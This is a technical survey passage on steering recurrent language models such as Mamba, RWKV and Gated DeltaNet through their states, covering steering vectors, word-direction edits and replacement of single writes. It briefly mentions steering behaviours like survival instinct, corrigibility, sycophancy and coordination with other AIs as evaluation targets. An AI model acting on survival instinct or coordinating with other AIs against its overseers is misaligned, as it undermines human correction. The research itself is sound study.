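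Young did count one kind of damage, the problems that the untuned model solved and the tuned one got wrong. There were four in a single run with all 24 recurrent layers tuned. Tuning only the first 8 layers led to two and gained about as much, while tuning only the last 8 led to none but gained just 13.1 points. One plausible reason is that changing the state in an early layer alters what every later layer reads and stores, including the attention layers, whose caches do not decay. A change in the last layers passes through much less of the model.

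## Steering vectors computed from contrasting examples

Unlike a learned initial state, which needs at least a short training run, a steering vector needs no training. A developer runs the model on texts that show some behaviour and on texts that don't, averages the internal activity over each group, subtracts one average from the other, and adds the difference back while the model is in use. Most work on this method concerns transformers, where the vector is added to the residual stream. In a recurrent model, it can also be added to the recurrent state.

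### Contrastive activation addition

*Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) recounts that researchers found the first steering vectors by optimisation, using gradient descent to search for a vector that made a model produce one particular sentence. They did this in LSTMs, an older recurrent design, and then in transformers, where the search took less computation because they applied the vector at only one layer and one token. They also averaged the vectors for positive Yelp reviews, subtracted the average for negative ones, and used the result to steer sentiment.

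Contrastive activation addition, which Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the search. It starts from $N$ pairs of texts, $x_i^+$ with the behaviour and $x_i^-$ without it, and takes the mean difference at one layer $\ell$:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h_\ell(x_i^+) - h_\ell(x_i^-)\bigr), \qquad h_{\ell,t} \leftarrow h_{\ell,t} + m\,v_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the residual stream at a chosen token, often the last one. Averaging mostly cancels whatever varies from pair to pair, such as the topic, and keeps what the pairs have in common. The second formula is the intervention, where the multiplier $m$ sets the strength and a negative $m$ pushes away from the behaviour. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) uses the method as a baseline with typical settings. It extracts and adds the vector at the same layer, the tenth,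 with a multiplier of 3.0 chosen on a small validation set.

### Taking the vector from the state

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, applied the same subtraction to the recurrent state and called it state steering. The formula is nearly the same, with the state replacing the residual stream, but the result is a different kind of object.

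Suppose the two texts in a pair are identical up to the last token. The state before that token, $S_{\tau-1}$, is then the same for both, and the difference afterwards is

$$S_\tau^+ - S_\tau^- = S_{\tau-1}(A_\tau^+ - A_\tau^-) + (b_\tau^+ - b_\tau^-)$$

The developer wants the second term, which is the difference between the two writes. The first term arises because the two tokens may make the layer's state decay at different rates, and it contains a faint trace of all the layer's earlier inputs. Averaging over many questions blurs that trace but doesn't necessarily remove it.

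A steering vector in the residual stream shifts every token by the same amount, whereas the effect of a state vector depends on each token's query. The state vector is also larger, with 81,920 numbers per layer in Mamba-2.8B compared with 2,560 in the residual stream, and all of them have to be estimated from the same examples.

### The first test, on Mamba and RWKV-v5

Paulo and colleagues expected recurrent models to be easier to steer than transformers, because the state compresses everything into one place. They fine-tuned Mamba-2.8B and the 7-billion-parameter RWKV-v5 on a chat dataset, OpenHermes 2.5. They compared Mamba with BTLM-3B, a transformer pretrained on the same data and fine-tuned the same way, and RWKV-v5 with Llama-2-7B-chat, a looser match because its pretraining data and chat training were different.

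Paulo and colleagues used Rimsky's two-way multiple-choice questions as examples. These cover seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction), hallucination, a preference for immediate reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. One question is whether the model consents to using more slang, as its developers would like. The two texts in a pair contain opposite answers, and the vector is computed at the position of the answer letter. Paulo and colleagues then steered with multipliers from −3 to 3 and measured how the probability of the behaviour changed.

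Steering the residual stream worked best in the middle layers of all four models. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba (survival instinct) and at most 0.2 in BTLM (hallucination). Mamba responded somewhat less than BTLM on a significant fraction of the behaviours, and sycophancy and refusal hardly changed. RWKV-v5 also responded less than Llama on some behaviours, but more steadily, since stronger steering did not always have a larger effect in Llama.

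These figures are probably generous, because for each multiplier Paulo and colleagues report the layer with the largest effect. This favours models with many layers. Mamba-2.8B has 64, while transformers of that size often have 32, so this choice is unlikely to explain Mamba's weaker response. A difference in vector size might explain it. They did not normalise the vectors, because activations have very different sizes in different models, so a multiplier of 2 does not add a vector of the same size in Mamba as in BTLM.

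Steering through the state also worked in both recurrent models. Using the two vectors together changed behaviour slightly more than using one, except for survival instinct in Mamba, where the combination did slightly worse. For every behaviour, the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest that steering the residual stream already alters the state, so adding the state vector has less effect. Alternatively, both vectors may encode the same contrast, and the response to it levels off. They did not try steering the residual stream while holding the states at their unsteered values, which would separate the two explanations.

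It is also somewhat unclear what "the state" covers. The AAAI conference version, *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (2025), has the same results and adds that a Mamba block carries two sets of numbers, one for the short convolution and one for the recurrence. The formula has a single symbol for the state, so the steering vector may include the convolution's buffer of recent tokens.

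Paulo and colleagues asked RWKV-v5 for a story about dogs and added a state vector once, at the last token before the reply. They computed each vector from a single pair of instructions. "Use French" minus "Write in English", at a multiplier of 0.5, produced a French story about a dog called Harry. "Use the style of a text message" minus "Use the style of a novel" also pulled the reply off topic. At 1.0 the model wrote a message about new AirPods that mentioned dogs only in a hashtag, and at 2.0 the whole reply was "U ok?".

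These are single examples with no success rates. They also don't show that the edit lasted. Once the first words are in French, the model is reading its own French output and would probably continue in French even if the edit had faded completely. Paulo and colleagues didn't compare the vector with the natural baseline of writing "Use French" in the prompt.

Later work confirms that editing the state can steer a model. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, edited only the states of Mamba models and made chosen words appear among the five likeliest next tokens, though they computed their directions from the model's derivatives instead of from contrasting examples. They too found that editing both the state and the residual stream can backfire. In Mamba-3, adding the residual-stream edit could undo a change that had succeeded through the state alone. No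 one seems to have repeated the original test of seven behaviours on newer designs such as Gated DeltaNet.

### Why repeated pushes build up

When developers steer a residual stream, they usually add the vector at every token, and the direct shift at that layer stays at $v$. In a recurrent state, the pushes add up. If a developer adds a state vector $E$ after every update, starting at the first token, the gap between the pushed state and the unpushed one is

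$$D_t = D_{t-1}A_t + E = E\,(I + A_t + A_{t-1}A_t + \cdots + A_2\cdots A_t)$$

as long as the text stays fixed. With a single decay factor $\alpha$, as in Mamba-2, the sum is $(1-\alpha^t)/(1-\alpha)$. The table gives its value, in multiples of one push.

| Decay factor per token | After 10 pushes | After 100 | After 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
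| 0.999 | 10.0 | 95 | 632 | 1,000 |

After ten tokens, the three rows are almost the same except for the first, but by the end they differ by a factor of a hundred. You therefore can't tell from a test on short replies how strong the push will become in a long one.

In Mamba-1 the push also changes direction, because each entry of the state has its own decay factor. An entry that keeps half its value per token levels off at twice the amount added per token, and one that keeps 99% levels off at 100 times that amount. If a steering vector adds equally to both entries, the accumulated push ends up almost entirely in the slower-decaying one. *Mamba Modulation* (2025) links Mamba's performance on texts longer than its training texts to the eigenvalues of its transition matrices, and improves that performance by rescaling them in each layer. The same eigenvalues determine where each entry levels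 off, so a developer who rescales them would have to choose the steering strength again.

Under the delta rule, how much the push builds up depends on the text. Suppose the push adds a value under a key $c$ at every token, and the decay gate is 1. If no later token has a key that overlaps $c$, the stored value grows by one push per token without limit. If every token's key is exactly $c$ and the write gate is 0.5, the stored value levels off at twice the size of one push. The push therefore builds up most under keys that the text rarely uses.

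Steering the residual stream only partly avoids the problem, because forcing changes every write in the layers above, and those changes accumulate too. In a transformer, attention weights sum to 1, so shifting every stored value by the same amount shifts their weighted average by that amount, however long the text. The equivalent weights for Mamba, derived in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), need not sum to 1.

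The simplest way to avoid the build-up is to add $E$ once, as Paulo and colleagues did for the stories, and accept that the edit fades. To keep the gap at $E$, a developer can add $E$ once and then, after each later update, add back what the layer has just removed, which is $E(I - A_t)$. In Mamba-2 this later addition is $(1-\alpha_t)E$, or 1% of $E$ when the decay factor is 0.99. The layer reads the same values as with a constant offset, but if the developer stops adding to the state, the shift fades over the following tokens instead of vanishing at once.

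In a model with the delta rule, the full top-up would also restore the edit after a newer value for its key had appeared in the text. Compensating only for the decay gate, again with $(1-\alpha_t)E$, lets the model overwrite the edit.

Another option is to make each edit depend on what the state already contains. Wang and Reid edit the state at every token of the prompt, in proportion to the state's component along the direction they want to replace. Once an edit has moved that component, the next edit has little left to move except what new tokens have added.

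### Multiplying activations at a bottleneck

Mohan and colleagues (ICML 2026) use "steering" in a different sense. They look for a layer that restricts the flow of information and multiply part of its activity by a constant, aiming to make the model more accurate in general. They use no contrasting examples and target no particular behaviour.

They developed the method on Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers, in these steps.

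1. Split the model's weights into sparsely used components and compute the entropy of each layer's components. It peaks at layer 20, at 1.19, compared with 1.02 in the layer before and 0.92 in the layer after.
2. Work out from the recurrence how much each token draws on earlier ones, and use this to weight the layer's activations. Keep the channels whose weighted activity varies most across a large body of text. This leaves 668 of 768 channels, which they call delta-sensitive subspaces.
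3. Set each one to zero in turn and measure next-token accuracy. For 435 of them, accuracy drops by more than 2%. For 155 it changes by 2% or less, and for the other 78 it improves.
4. Multiply the 435 by 5 and the 155 by 2 at every token, and leave the rest alone.

The intervention amplifies 590 of the 768 channels, which is a broad target for something described as a bottleneck. For other models, Mohan and colleagues find the corresponding layer and apply the same factors. According to their conference slides, that layer is 83% to 90% of the way through the network in five sizes of Mamba.

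The reported average gain across six benchmarks is 8.27%, measured in next-token accuracy according to the slides. The abstract on the ICML site gives this average for five models, while the longer version of the paper gives the same figure for seven. The average in the longer version is 23.0% when cases with no improvement are excluded. On a search task in 1,000-token texts, steering raised Mamba-130M's score from 84% to 92%.

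Other numbers in the paper make the gain hard to trust. Mohan and colleagues report the largest improvement, 17.5%, on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, yet in their comparison of layers the steered model scores 72.5% on IFEval, the same as the unsteered one. The same passage gives an average improvement of 23.32% for Mamba, which is larger than the supposed maximum. They chose the factor of 5 from a sweep in which accuracy rose from 47.0% to 48.5%, but in that sweep factors of 1.5, 2 and 3 gave 43.0%, 47.4% and 46.0%. Such jumps between neighbouring settings suggest that the noise is larger than the gain. Accuracy fell clearly from a factor of 20 upwards, to 28.7% at 100.

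The intervention almost certainly does not write into the recurrent state. The published algorithm multiplies an array containing one 768-entry vector per token. That matches the width of the residual stream in Mamba-130M, whereas a layer's recurrent state has 1,536 channels with 16 numbers each. One diagram in the paper marks a component inside the recurrence, the projection that sets the step size $w_t$, but that projection has 1,536 outputs, not 768. Changing it would alter how fast the state fades and how strongly new tokens enter, without writing to the state directly.

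The size of the multiplier is further evidence that it acts outside the recurrence. Multiplying the state by 5 at every token, with a decay factor of 0.9, would make its old contents grow 4.5 times per token, or more than three million times in ten tokens. Outside the recurrence, a factor of 5 multiplies each token's activations only once. This leaves layer 20's state unchanged, but the three layers above it receive the amplified output and store what they compute from it.

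## Steering the state towards a named concept

Wang and Reid used derivatives instead of contrasting examples to find a direction in the recurrent state for every word in the vocabulary. Moving the state along a word's direction makes the model more likely to output that word. They then edited the state along these directions to replace one word with another, such as Canada with Brazil. This kind of edit is closer to correcting a single item in memory than changing a model's style is.

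The experiments covered Mamba-1 (2.8 billion parameters), Mamba-2 (2.7 billion) and Mamba-3 (1.5 billion), a 2026 design whose state entries rotate as well as shrink. They also covered Nemotron-3.5, an NVIDIA hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, and, for comparison, the transformer Pythia-2.8B.

### A direction for every word

The directions come from the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced for transformers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. This one gives the change in each number of the model's final layer per small change in each number of an earlier layer. For the recurrent state $s_{\ell,t}$ of layer $\ell$ at token $t$, written out as one long vector, Wang and Reid compute

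$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial s_{\ell,t}}\sum_{u\ge t} z_u\right], \qquad d_w \propto J_\ell^\top W_w$$

where $z_u$ is the final layer's residual stream at token $u$, and $W_w$ is the row of the output matrix that scores the word $w$. The average runs over 1,000 passages of up to 128 tokens from Wikipedia. Averaging keeps the effect that a change has in most contexts and cancels effects specific to one passage. The result $d_w$ is the direction in the state that, on average, most raises the score of $w$ now or later in the text.

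This full lens includes the effect of a change through both the layer's readout at the current token and the later states. Wang and Reid also fitted a readout-only lens, which leaves out the effect through that layer's later states.

The lens can also be used to read a state, by multiplying the state by $J_\ell$ and scoring the result against the vocabulary to get a ranked list of words. When Mamba-2 was given a question about what lies north of the state that contains the Space Needle, Seattle ranked first in one middle layer's state from the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt, although the prompt never mentions the city. In the residual stream, Seattle dropped out of the top 100 in every layer partway through the prompt, then came back at the last token. Wang and Reid also fed the models lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words still appeared in the top five of at least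 one layer's state. The averages were 7.5 words for Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2, 5.9 for Mamba-3 and 3.1 for Nemotron. These counts measure what the lens can recover, and they depend heavily on how many layers one reads. Mamba-1's count was 0.3 when they used only some of its layers.

A word's absence from the list is weak evidence that the state doesn't hold it. In a question about the month of the emerald birthstone, May never reached the state's top 100, yet Mamba-2 gave the correct month number. As Wang and Reid explained in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a study of transformers that reuse their layers, the lens can't distinguish an absent concept from one that is present but not currently affecting the output. Someone checking whether a state still holds a deleted password could therefore miss it.

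### Three ways to swap two words

Let $x$ be the vector to edit, either the state or the residual stream. Let $a$ be the direction of the word to remove (the source) and $b$ the direction of the word to insert (the target), both scaled to length 1. Wang and Reid compare three edits.

| Edit | New value of $x$ |
|---|---|
| Signed projection transfer | $x + (x^\top a)(b-a)$ |
| Sign-guarded steering | $x + \lvert x^\top a\rvert(b-a)$ |
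| Coordinate exchange | $x + V(P-I)V^{+}x$ |

Signed transfer measures how far $x$ extends along the source direction, removes that amount and adds the same amount along the target direction. The guarded version uses the absolute value of that measurement. Coordinate exchange uses the pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ of the matrix $V$, whose columns are $a$ and $b$, to find the coordinates of $x$ along these two directions, then swaps them with $P$.

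The three differ mainly when the source coordinate is negative. For example, a state might have two numbers, with the source word pointing along the first axis and the target word along the second.

| Edit | Starting from (3, 1) | Starting from (−3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed transfer | (0, 4) | (0, −2) |
| Sign-guarded | (0, 4) | (−6, 4) |
| Exchange | (1, 3) | (1, −3) |

When the source and target coordinates are (3, 1), all three edits raise the target coordinate. From (−3, 1), signed transfer and exchange lower it, which makes the model less likely to say the word they were meant to insert, while the guarded edit raises it to 4. The guarded edit always raises the target coordinate relative to the source coordinate by $2|x^\top a|(1-a^\top b)$, which is never negative. But from (−3, 1) it doesn't replace the source concept with the target, because it pushes the source coordinate further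 from zero.

A state may contain the source word even when the coordinate is negative. In Mamba-2's states, the directions of two words are often almost parallel. For 20% to 38% of the combinations of word pair and layer, a standard single-precision calculation would have treated them as one direction, so Wang and Reid switched to double precision. When all the directions share a large common part, $x^\top a$ mostly measures that part, and its sign indicates little about any particular word. The edit is also small when $a$ and $b$ are nearly parallel, because $b-a$ is short. At a cosine of 0.99, its length is only 0.14.

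The guarded edit can also build up from token to token when the source coordinate is negative, although scaling each push to the state's contents normally prevents this. A second application takes (−6, 4) to (−12, 10). Each application multiplies the source coordinate by $2 - a^\top b$, before any decay. At a cosine of 0.9 and no decay, the coordinate grows by a factor of 1.1 per token, or nearly sevenfold after 20 tokens.

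### Making the model say the word

In the verbal-report test, the model sees three short questions with answers, such as a request for a fruit answered with "Grape", and then must name a member of another category, such as a country. In one trial, Mamba-1 would have answered Canada, and the edit replaced Canada with Brazil, which had ranked 20th. An edit counts as successful if the target word enters the five most likely next tokens. Wang and Reid used only targets that had ranked below tenth, and edited the middle half of the layers.

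The table gives the number of successes. The random column has three runs, each with a random direction scaled to the size of the guarded edit.

| Model (trials) | Signed, state and residual | Exchange, state and residual | Guarded, state and residual | Signed, state only | Exchange, state only | Guarded, state only | Random, state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 (446) | 446 | 85 | 426 | 32 | 31 | 290 | 0, 0, 0 |
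| Mamba-2 (335) | 47 | 114 | 333 | 0 | 1 | 258 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Mamba-3 (728) | 703 | 207 | 677 | 115 | 7 | 662 | 3, 5, 10 |
| Nemotron (621) | 583 | 130 | 621 | 7 | 0 | 489 | 17, 11, 3 |

The main result is that the guarded edit beat coordinate exchange when both the state and the residual stream were edited. It succeeded in 333 of 335 trials on Mamba-2, where exchange succeeded in 114, and in all 621 on Nemotron, where exchange succeeded in 130. But exchange is a weak baseline. Though Gurnee and colleagues give its formula, they describe using signed transfer in their own verbal-report test. Compared with signed transfer, the guarded edit did much better on Mamba-2, a little better on Nemotron, and slightly worse on Mamba-1 and Mamba-3. On Pythia, which has only the residual stream to edit, signed transfer succeeded in all 399 trials and the guarded edit in 298.

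The guard makes a much clearer difference when only the state is edited. Guarded transfer beat both alternatives by a wide margin on all four models, and random pushes of the same size almost never worked. On Mamba-2, the target word became the most likely next token in 203 of 335 trials, so the result does not depend on the top-five criterion. Signed and guarded transfer are identical wherever the source coordinate is positive. Signed transfer had no successes on Mamba-2 and guarded transfer had 258, so negative coordinates must account for the difference and must be common in that model's states.

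Wang and Reid did not match edit sizes between methods, so part of the guarded edit's advantage may come from making larger edits. Two further tests on Mamba-2 help separate the effects of direction and size. When they reversed the guarded edit, it never succeeded, and the target word fell in rank in all 335 trials. When they instead fixed the size of each edit at a level typical of signed transfer, successes fell from 258 to 49, although the target still rose in rank in 332 trials. The edit's direction therefore explains the step from 0 to 49 successes, and most of the remaining successes needed a larger edit.

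Editing the residual stream and the state together can overshoot. In the Brazil trial, the guarded edit put Brazil first when applied to the residual stream alone and second when applied to the state alone. With both edits, Brazil fell to rank 11,560 and the model answered with the fragment "b". Over all trials, adding the state edit to the residual edit gained 42 successes on Mamba-2 but lost 36 on Mamba-3.

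### Naming a word placed in the state

Swapping two words changes an answer the model was about to give. Wang and Reid also tested whether a model could name a word unrelated to the text. They tell the model in the prompt that a researcher may have inserted a thought into its activations, and ask what the thought is about. While the model reads the question, they add the direction of a word such as "lightning" to the state, at eight times the average size of the state's own activity. They also write the start of the model's answer, which claims to have detected a thought and stops just before the word. The test is whether the inserted word is the most likely next token.

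| Model | Word inserted in the state | Word inserted in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 0 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Mamba-2 | 4 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Mamba-3 | 49 of 101 | 6 of 101 |
| Nemotron | 93 of 99 | 0 of 99 |

Without the insertion, "lightning" ranked 18,967th in Mamba-3 and 25,338th in Nemotron. The state result is strong for those two models, since the word has to last through the supplied part of the answer. It does not show that the models would notice an insertion on their own, because the supplied text already claims that they did. The inserted word might also have come up after any prompt that called for a noun. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that an inserted word affected the output where the model was asked to name its thought, but not at earlier points in its reply. Wang and Reid recorded only the one prediction.

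A model may fail to name a concept inserted into its state even when swapping concepts there changes its answers. Swaps in Mamba-1's state steered 290 of 446 answers, but the model never named an inserted word. In the looped-transformer study, Wang and Reid found that swaps succeeded in 98% of trials in Huginn, a transformer that runs a small block of layers repeatedly, but the model named none of 97 inserted concepts. Ouro, a looped model trained to produce readable output after every loop, named 31%, and they thought this training might be the reason. That explanation can't account for naming in Mamba-3 and Nemotron, which do not loop over their layers. The models in the newer study differ in size, training data and design, so it is unclear what sets Mamba-3 and Nemotron apart from the other two.

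### Making the model reason with the word

Correcting a memory usually means also changing the answers that depend on it. If a state records that a user lives in Canada and the user has moved to Brazil, the model should also change its answer about the local currency. Wang and Reid tested this with 90 two-hop questions, where the model must infer an unstated concept and then use it. In a question about an animal's nose, they replaced elephant with snake, and the target answer was "tongue". In a question about Einstein's first name, they replaced Einstein with Newton, and the target answer was "Isaac".

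In each table cell, the first number counts requested answers, and the second counts cases where the model gave the inserted concept itself, such as "snake" or "Newton".

| Model | Correct before any edit | Guarded, state only | Guarded, state and residual | Signed, state and residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 20 | 1 / 0 | 4 / 55 | 11 / 12 |
| Mamba-2 | 25 | 2 / 10 | 6 / 37 | 1 / 3 |
| Mamba-3 | 27 | 16 / 14 | 0 / 74 | 14 / 21 |
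| Nemotron | 49 | 5 / 31 | 1 / 73 | 31 / 5 |

The edit that was best at making models say a word was usually poor at making them use it. With guarded edits to both the state and the residual stream, all four recurrent models answered the Einstein question with "Newton". Mamba-3 was an exception when only the state was edited. It gave the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, 15 of which it had not given before the edit, while random pushes of the same size never produced more than one. Adding the residual edit removed all 16 successes, and in 11 of them the model gave the inserted concept instead. On the elephant question, it answered "tongue" with the state edit alone and "snake" with both edits.

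One explanation is that the lens directions are built to make a model output a word, so a strong push along them, especially in the residual stream at the last token, produces the word before any later layer can use it. Wang and Reid list competition between outputs and growing edit size among the possible causes, but their records are not enough to tell which is right. They always edited every token of the prompt, so weaker edits in fewer places would test the first explanation. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping an unstated concept takes effect earlier in the network than swapping the final answer, typically by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that edits in the later layers may do more harm than good.

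The low rates also reflect how small the models are. Mamba-3 answered only 27 of the 90 questions correctly before any edit. Under a slightly different protocol, signed transfer on Mamba-3's state, using the readout-only lens, produced the requested answer in 14 of the 29 questions that the model had originally got right. That is the best evidence in the study that editing a recurrent state can change what a model reasons from. Gurnee and colleagues redirected 54% of two-hop answers in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, all much larger transformers. In Nemotron, signed transfer produced the requested answer in 31 of 90 questions with both edits, 31 with the residual edit alone, and none with the state edit alone.

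Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the strongest word directions from Mamba-2's state at every token in the middle half of the layers. The model still answered all 37 questions it had answered correctly before. Removing directions from the residual stream in the same way left only 22 correct. So the readable content of the state was not necessary for those answers, perhaps because the residual stream or other parts of the state carried the same information.

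In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) propose a stricter criterion for this kind of edit, under which an edit changes what a model computes from only if a later operation uses the edited value. They trained 7-billion-parameter transformers to track the state of a puzzle and write it down after each move. They then changed the model's internal representation of one written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, against about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had supplied a state for the model to compute from and not just an answer.

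By contrast, the ordinary steering vectors that worked on two language tasks were 77 and 26 times larger than the natural change in the model's activations when it does the task. Edits of natural size had little effect. By this criterion, making a model say "Brazil" is weak evidence that its memory has changed, while getting "tongue" after inserting "snake" is real but limited evidence that it has.

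A closer test of that kind makes the same swap under several different questions. For example, Wang and Reid replaced France with Canada in questions whose answers depend on the country, so that the answer to a question about the capital should become Ottawa. Guarded edits to Mamba-3's state produced the requested answer in 10 of 192 trials, compared with 2 without an edit. The same kind of edit to Nemotron's state produced it in 12 trials, compared with none. When Wang and Reid also edited the residual stream, the models instead gave the inserted word itself, such as "Canada", in 51 to 131 of the 192 trials.

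All these tests score only the next token or two, so they can't show whether an edit damaged the rest of the memory. The 80-word lists could be used to check this by replacing one word in the state, counting how many of the others are still readable, and testing whether the model can still recite them.

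## Replacing and removing single updates in a matrix state

Wang and Reid moved a model's states along a word's direction at every token of the prompt. A narrower edit changes only the update made at a single token. A developer can delete that update knowing only what the layer added there. Replacing it also requires a suitable substitute, and Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, tried to learn a set of substitutes from the states of a running model.

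### The shape of one write

At each token, a matrix-state layer adds the table $vk^\top$ to its state, usually scaled by a gate. With the value (2, 1) and the key (3, 0, 1), for example, the write is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}6&0&2\\3&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each write is a rank-one matrix, since every row is a multiple of the key and every column is a multiple of the value. In Qwen3.5's Gated DeltaNet layers, this matrix has 16,384 entries, all determined by the 256 numbers in the key and value.

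An edit with the same rank-one form as a single update, $uc^\top$, stores one value $u$ under one key $c$, so it changes only the answers to queries that overlap with $c$. An arbitrary matrix of the same size is a sum of up to 128 such entries, so it can change the answer to every query. Rank one therefore limits how much of the memory an edit can reach, but edits don't have to be rank one to work. Learned initial states and steering vectors, for example, are full matrices.

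### Training the dictionary

Young used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few pieces from a large dictionary. Researchers usually train these on the residual stream, where each piece is a vector. Young trained one on the states of a single Gated DeltaNet head in Qwen3.5-0.8B, recorded while the model read 5,000 web texts of 1,024 tokens each. The autoencoder approximates each state as

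$$S_t - M \approx \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }32} a_i\,u_i c_i^\top$$

where $M$ is the average state. An encoder gives each of the 2,048 pieces a weight $a_i$, and the sum keeps only the 32 largest. Training adjusts the encoder and the pieces to reduce the squared error, with an extra term that revives unused pieces. Even so, only 316 pieces were active on the validation texts.

Restricting each piece to rank one reduced it from 16,384 numbers to 256. The restriction raised the reconstruction error by 4% to 8% in layers 1 and 9 and by 75% in layer 17.

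The paper's update formula puts keys in the rows of the state, but its read formula puts them in the columns. Keys and values both have 128 numbers in this model, so code would run with either layout, and it isn't clear which half of a piece acts as the key. The formulas here put keys in the columns, as the read formula does.

A more important problem is that the dictionary is trained on states, while the main test replaces single writes. A state after 500 tokens is a decayed sum of 500 writes, and training does not reward a dictionary element for resembling any one of them.

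### The replacement test

The test runs at tokens where a chosen piece has the largest weight.

1. Subtract the token's own write from the state, and add the piece in its place, scaled to the same overall size.
2. Let the model continue, and measure the KL divergence between its output probabilities and those of the unedited model.
3. Do the same with the write deleted and nothing put in its place.
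4. Do the same with a random rank-one table of the same size.

The learned piece wins at a position if its KL divergence is lower than that of deletion.

| Model | Positions | Learned piece beats deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, three layers | 4,851 | 92.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9, wider set of pieces | 2,426 | 89.8% |
| Mamba-2-370M | 2,500 | 88.1% |
| DeltaNet-1.3B | 395 | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 600 | 48% |
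| RWKV-7-1.5B | 6,591 | 45.3% |

In layer 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the median KL divergence was 0.40 for the learned piece, 1.09 for deletion and 2.02 for the random table. The positions from that layer in the first row come from only eight pieces, so the second row matters more. It covers 87 pieces that had enough positions to score, and the result is almost as good. Fifteen of the layer's 16 heads gave results between 82.6% and 93.2%, and the remaining head had no positions to test.

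It is harder to say why the pieces work. Replacing a write with a piece of the same size leaves a smaller error in the state than deleting the write only if the cosine between the piece and the write exceeds 0.5. Young sorted the active pieces into 222 "registers", which partly resemble the model's own writes (average cosine 0.26), and 94 "bundles", which don't (average cosine close to zero). So a typical swap leaves a larger error in the state than deletion does, but a smaller error in the output. Bundles beat deletion 89.0% of the time and registers 91.4%, a difference that could be chance. One piece with a cosine of 0.012 beat deletion at 94% of its 300 positions.

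Resemblance to the write therefore can't be the main reason. The pieces come from states, so the most active piece probably points towards something the state already contains a lot of, and adding a little more of it may do less harm than adding a random new entry. That would explain why the random table did worst, but not why replacing a write with a piece that doesn't resemble it works better than deleting the write.

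The sizes of these effects are also puzzling. For a typical register, deleting one write in one head changed the model's most likely next token at 70% of positions, and swapping in the learned piece still changed it at 42%. But when Young deleted every write at which a register was active, across 20 passages, the prediction loss rose by only 0.005 bits per token. The paper also gives a median KL divergence of 0.0004 to 0.0007 for individual registers. Pooling pieces with medians that low could not give a median of 0.40, so the two figures must come from different procedures. Swapping a write for an exact copy of itself should give a divergence of zero, so any result above zero would show how much of the 0.40 comes from the way the test replays the text.

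Young argues that a dictionary's pieces have to match the shape of the model's own write, but a comparison in the paper's appendix only partly supports this. Young trained an ordinary dictionary with unrestricted pieces, rebuilt each state from it, and reduced the result to its closest rank-one matrix. On Qwen3.5-0.8B, this beat deletion at 91.36% of positions, compared with 91.25% for the rank-one dictionary. On Mamba-2, it beat deletion at 76.30% of positions, compared with 82.85% for the rank-one dictionary.

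### A formula for the change in a word's score

A developer who writes into a state would like to know in advance what the edit will do to the output. Suppose the edit $\varepsilon\,uc^\top$ enters the state after token $\tau$, with $c$ of length 1 and $\varepsilon$ setting the strength. At each later token $s$, a Gated DeltaNet layer shrinks the edit by the decay gate $\alpha_s$, and the delta rule removes part of it if $c$ overlaps with the new key. If that overlap is negligible at every token up to $t$, only the decay matters, and reading with the query $q_t$ changes the head's output by

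$$\Delta_t q_t \approx \varepsilon\Bigl(\prod_{s=\tau+1}^{t}\alpha_s\Bigr)(c^\top q_t)\,u$$

The head's output matrix $W_O$ carries this change into the residual stream, and the model scores each word $w$ with its row $W_w$ of the final output matrix. If the layers in between pass the change along without turning it, the word's logit (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities) changes by

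$$\Delta \ell_w \approx \varepsilon\Bigl(\prod_{s=\tau+1}^{t}\alpha_s\Bigr)\,(c^\top q_t)\,(u^\top W_O^\top W_w)$$

The change in a word's logit is the edit's remaining strength, times the match between its key and the current query, times the match between its value and the direction that raises that logit. For example, an edit of strength 1 that decays by a factor of 0.99 per token has strength 0.82 after 20 tokens. If its key matches the query by 0.5 and its value matches that direction by 2, the logit rises by 0.82, which multiplies the word's odds by about 2.3.

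The formula ignores what the delta rule removes, which is safe for short distances and unrelated text. If later keys pointed in random directions, each would remove $\beta/128$ of the edit on average. With a write gate of 0.5, a third of the edit would be gone after 100 tokens and 98% after 1,000, on top of the ordinary decay. The approximation fails as soon as the text returns to the same key, because the layer then overwrites some or all of the edit while the formula still counts it. This is the usual case when correcting a stored fact, because a conversation where the fact matters tends to mention its subject again.

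The formula also omits forcing, the changes that the edit has caused in the layers above since token $\tau$. The formula would need a new derivation for Kimi Delta Attention and for the Gated DeltaNet-2 of Hatamizadeh and colleagues, whose gates act separately on each key dimension.

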